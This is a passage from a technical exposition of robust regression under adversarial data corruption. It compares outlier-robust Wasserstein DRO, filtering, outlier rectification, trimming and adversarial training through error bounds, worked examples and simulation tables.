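Here z is an observed record, ξ is the point the adversary moves it to, and ℓ(ξ) is the loss there. λ₁ sets the penalty for ending far from the centre, and λ₂ sets the penalty for the distance moved. CVaR is the average of the largest 1 − ε share of the records' penalized losses. A distant outlier has a very low penalized loss, because the penalty is large whether the adversary leaves it in place or moves it back. It therefore falls into the share ε that the average leaves out.

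The analyst minimises over β, λ₁ and λ₂ together. This is a convex problem of finite size if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. The absolute loss meets this condition because it is the larger of r and −r, but the squared loss does not.

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss, the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. For the absolute loss, L is √(1 + ‖β*‖²). Nietert and colleagues prove that the excess risk is at most of order

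L(ρ + √(dε))

where d counts the inputs and responses together. The first term covers the small movements, since moving records by an average of ρ changes the average loss by at most Lρ. The second covers the replaced records. With variance at most 1 in each of d directions, a share ε of genuine records can lie as far as √(d/ε) from the centre. Losing them can then change the average loss by about ε × √(d/ε), which is √(dε).

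No method can improve on this order for every problem of this kind. Suppose x and y are vectors of equal length and every observed record is zero. In the clean distribution, most records could be zero while a small fraction ε are far from zero, with either y = x or y = −x. If the adversary replaces those distant records with zeros, the analyst sees the same data in both cases and has to guess the relationship. A wrong guess increases the loss by about L√(dε). The adversary can also hide a shift of length ρ in all the responses, and a wrong guess about that shift increases the loss by Lρ.

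That construction needs many responses. In regression with one response, the loss depends on the record only through y − xᵀβ, and the bound improves to L(ρ + √ε). For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, √ε is 0.32, while √(dε) is 1. The computable method for this bound limits the variance in each direction separately and finds the centre by filtering. Its proof also assumes that the adversary adds bad records without removing good ones.

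Sampling error adds another term of order √d·n^(−1/d) for n records. With d = 10, halving this term requires 1,024 times as many records.

In the experiment with C = 8, Nietert and colleagues set d to 10 and used between 10 and 100 records, with 20 runs at each size. The true corrupted share was 10%, and they ran their method assuming 0%, 10% or 20%. The excess risk was low when they assumed 10% or 20%. Halving or doubling the radius also made little difference. They plotted the excess risks as curves without listing values. In a second experiment, with C = 100, 20 records and d between 5 and 40, they compared the limit on total spread with the limit in each direction to show the advantage of the latter.

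The only outside baseline was standard Wasserstein DRO with the absolute loss, which the corruption was designed to defeat. LTS would probably do well on the same data. If it dropped the 10 corrupted records out of 100, the rest would differ from the true plane only by the 0.1 shift in their responses, and the excess risk would be about 0.025 by a rough calculation. The experiment supports the theory but gives no reason to prefer this method to trimming. On a classification task, the gap between this method and the standard one was smaller because outliers there could not make the excess risk grow without limit.

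### Filtering first

In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) found a simpler method that handles the two tasks separately. The analyst first filters the data and then runs standard Wasserstein DRO on what is left.

The filter resembles the one that Pensia and colleagues applied in the 40-variable simulation, but it treats all the suspicious directions at once. It finds every direction in which the records vary more than a fixed limit and measures each record's distance from the mean across those directions combined. It then deletes each record in the farthest 6ε share with a probability proportional to its squared distance. It repeats this until the excess variance, summed over the directions, is below a threshold proportional to ε + ρ²/ε.

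The ρ²/ε in the threshold allows for the small movements. An average movement of ρ lets the adversary move a share ε of the records by ρ/ε each, which adds about ε × (ρ/ε)² = ρ²/ε to the variance. Without this term, the filter would keep deleting records that had only moved a little. The 2023 paper had already shown that an ordinary filter, which checks one direction at a time, can leave an error of order √d·ρ instead of ρ when the error is measured over the whole distribution. An adversary can cause this by spreading some of the movement thinly over all d directions while a more conspicuous group of records diverts the filter.

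For regression with one response, the excess risk is now at most of order L(ρ + √ε + √(d/n)), apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of records therefore halves the sampling term, √(d/n), whatever the number of inputs. The adversary can replace good records as well as add bad ones. The bound holds with probability at least two thirds when ε is below some small constant and there are at least about d·log(d)/ε records.

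With the absolute loss, the second step is least absolute deviations with a penalty proportional to ‖(β, −1)‖, which makes the method easy to run. But the support for the method is theoretical, and the constants in the published algorithm were chosen to make the proofs work. For clean data with variance 1, the filter treats a direction as suspicious only if its variance exceeds 2,500. The leverage points in the 40-variable simulation raised the variance of the inputs by a factor of about 600, so this filter would have kept all ten. Applying it in practice would require much smaller limits.

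### Moving suspect records instead of deleting them

Automatic outlier rectification, the best-case method of Blanchet and colleagues, protects against outliers but not against later changes to the inputs. For linear regression with the absolute loss, the method makes its optimal correction by moving records onto the fitted plane one at a time, starting with the largest residual, until it uses up a budget. The last record may move only part of the way.

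As in LTS, fully correcting a record amounts to deleting it, but here the budget, rather than a fixed count, determines how many records the method corrects. If moving a record uses budget equal to the square root of the distance moved, moving the 12 in the five-record example onto the line of slope 2 uses an average budget of 0.42, while moving the four sound records onto the line of slope 12 uses 0.73. A budget between these values gives a slope near 2, but above 0.73 both lines fit perfectly, so fit alone cannot be used to choose the right one.

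Blanchet and colleagues simulated records around the line y = 0.1 − 0.8x and added outliers whose inputs were about 4 higher on average and whose responses followed a parallel line 10 units above. The table gives the average loss over 100 trials on the records that were not outliers, with the same budget throughout.

| Share of outliers | Least squares | Least absolute deviations | Huber | Rectification |
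| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.57 | 1.81 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| 40% | 1.77 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 0.68 |
| 45% | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| 49% | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.88 | 0.87 |

Rectification had less than half the loss of the other methods throughout. But its error bars are wide, between ±0.43 and ±0.64, and the true line would have a mean absolute error of only 0.16. The objective is not convex, and even the best of ten random starts per trial probably ended at a poor solution some of the time. None of the three other methods resists leverage points, so this comparison too omits the obvious alternative, LTS. In a separate test on estimating a mean, rectification did beat a trimmed mean that was given the exact share of outliers.

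The comparison on nearly 2,000 sets of option prices did include a method that deletes outliers before fitting. Rectification had a mean percentage error of 22.5%, compared with 23.6% for delete-then-fit and 29.4% for a fit without any outlier removal. Deleting outliers before fitting therefore gave most of the improvement that rectification did.

### Two simpler combinations

An analyst may want to protect against both bad training records and a test-time attack. In principle, the 2023 method can be extended to do this. If the analyst enlarges the radius by the attacker's limit and loosens the spread limit a little, the candidate distributions include the attacked one, so the minimised worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under attack. But two simpler combinations use only tools from the earlier cases.

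The first is adversarial training with an absolute or Huber loss. Two sets of experiments are relevant to the absolute-loss version, if we treat a penalty on ‖(β, −1)‖ as close enough to one on ‖β‖. It did better than squared-loss methods in Chen and Paschalidis's simulations, but it failed against leverage points as the baseline in the 2023 experiments. The Huber version has the same weakness, so it should fail against them too. Filtering the inputs beforehand ought to help both.

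The second combination is an outlier-resistant fit followed by shrinkage. The analyst estimates the true coefficients by LTS or filtered Huber, then applies the second stage of a two-stage estimator for attacked inputs, such as the one by Xing and colleagues. Their theory covers clean training data, so what follows is a calculation, not an experimental result.

The table uses the one-input Gaussian example again, with a true slope of 1, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an attack radius of 0.5. An adversary replaces the responses of a tenth of the training records with −100 where the input is positive and 100 where it is negative. The table gives each method's slope with unlimited data and its adversarial risk on clean new records. For comparison, always predicting zero has an adversarial risk of 1.25.

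| Method | Slope | Adversarial risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | −7.08 | 124 |
| Adversarial training, squared loss | −0.90 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial training, absolute loss | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial training, Huber loss, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| LTS, dropping 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| LTS, then shrinkage | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The two-step method reaches the best possible risk here because LTS removes exactly the corrupted records. Changing the loss within adversarial training removes most of the damage, but the outliers still lower the slope, and the penalty lowers it further. With the absolute loss, the result is slightly worse than that of LTS alone, which has no protection against attack. If the outliers had raised the slope, the two effects would have partly cancelled, and the absolute loss would have given a slope of 0.64 and a risk of 0.80.

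Errors in the first step carry over to the second, often in a milder form. If the first step gave a slope of 0.9 instead of 1, the shrunken slope would be about 0.63 and the adversarial risk 0.80 instead of 0.79. The second step also needs the noise level and the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the analyst must estimate both from the records left after trimming or filtering. Inconspicuous poisoning would defeat this approach, as it defeats trimming alone.

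### What the analyst has to know

All these methods need settings that the data cannot fully supply. For the 2023 method, Nietert and colleagues find that matching the bound for known parameters requires knowing ρ and at least one of ε and the spread σ, up to constant factors. Upper bounds on all three also give a valid guarantee, but the excess risk grows with those upper bounds instead of the true values.

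The five-record example shows why ε and σ cannot both be unknown. The readings 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 are consistent with no corruption and a spread of at least 4.5 around the centre, or with 20% corruption and no spread. An analyst who knows ε can estimate σ from the data by starting with a small value and doubling it until some candidate distribution satisfies all the conditions. This overshoots by at most a factor of two. The same search works for ε when σ is known.

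No such search exists for ρ, because a shift of every record cannot be detected from the data. Nietert and colleagues prove this with an artificial loss, z/θ + θ, where z is a nonnegative quantity and the analyst chooses θ. If every observed z is 0, an analyst who chooses θ = 1 expects a loss of 1. But if the adversary lowered every z from 1,000 to 0, the true loss is 1,001, while the best choice, θ ≈ 32, would have given a loss of about 63. For any θ the analyst picks, a large enough shift can make the loss arbitrarily worse than that of the best choice.

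Blanchet and colleagues choose their budget by cross-validation. With option prices, they could also check whether the fitted surface was smooth, as financial theory predicts. This check does not require clean validation records. Without such a check, outliers in the validation records can distort the choice of budget.

In the two-step combination, the settings are separate. The first step needs an upper bound on the corrupted share, and the second needs the attacker's radius, which cannot be estimated from the training data if the attack has not yet happened. Adversarial training with a resistant loss also needs the radius and, with the Huber loss, a threshold k. The radius and threshold interact because the attack adds δ‖β‖* to every residual before the loss applies its cap. In the Gaussian example, at a slope of 0.73, the attack adds 0.37 to residuals that average about 0.45. A threshold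 that suits clean residuals would then put many uncorrupted records on the linear part of the loss.
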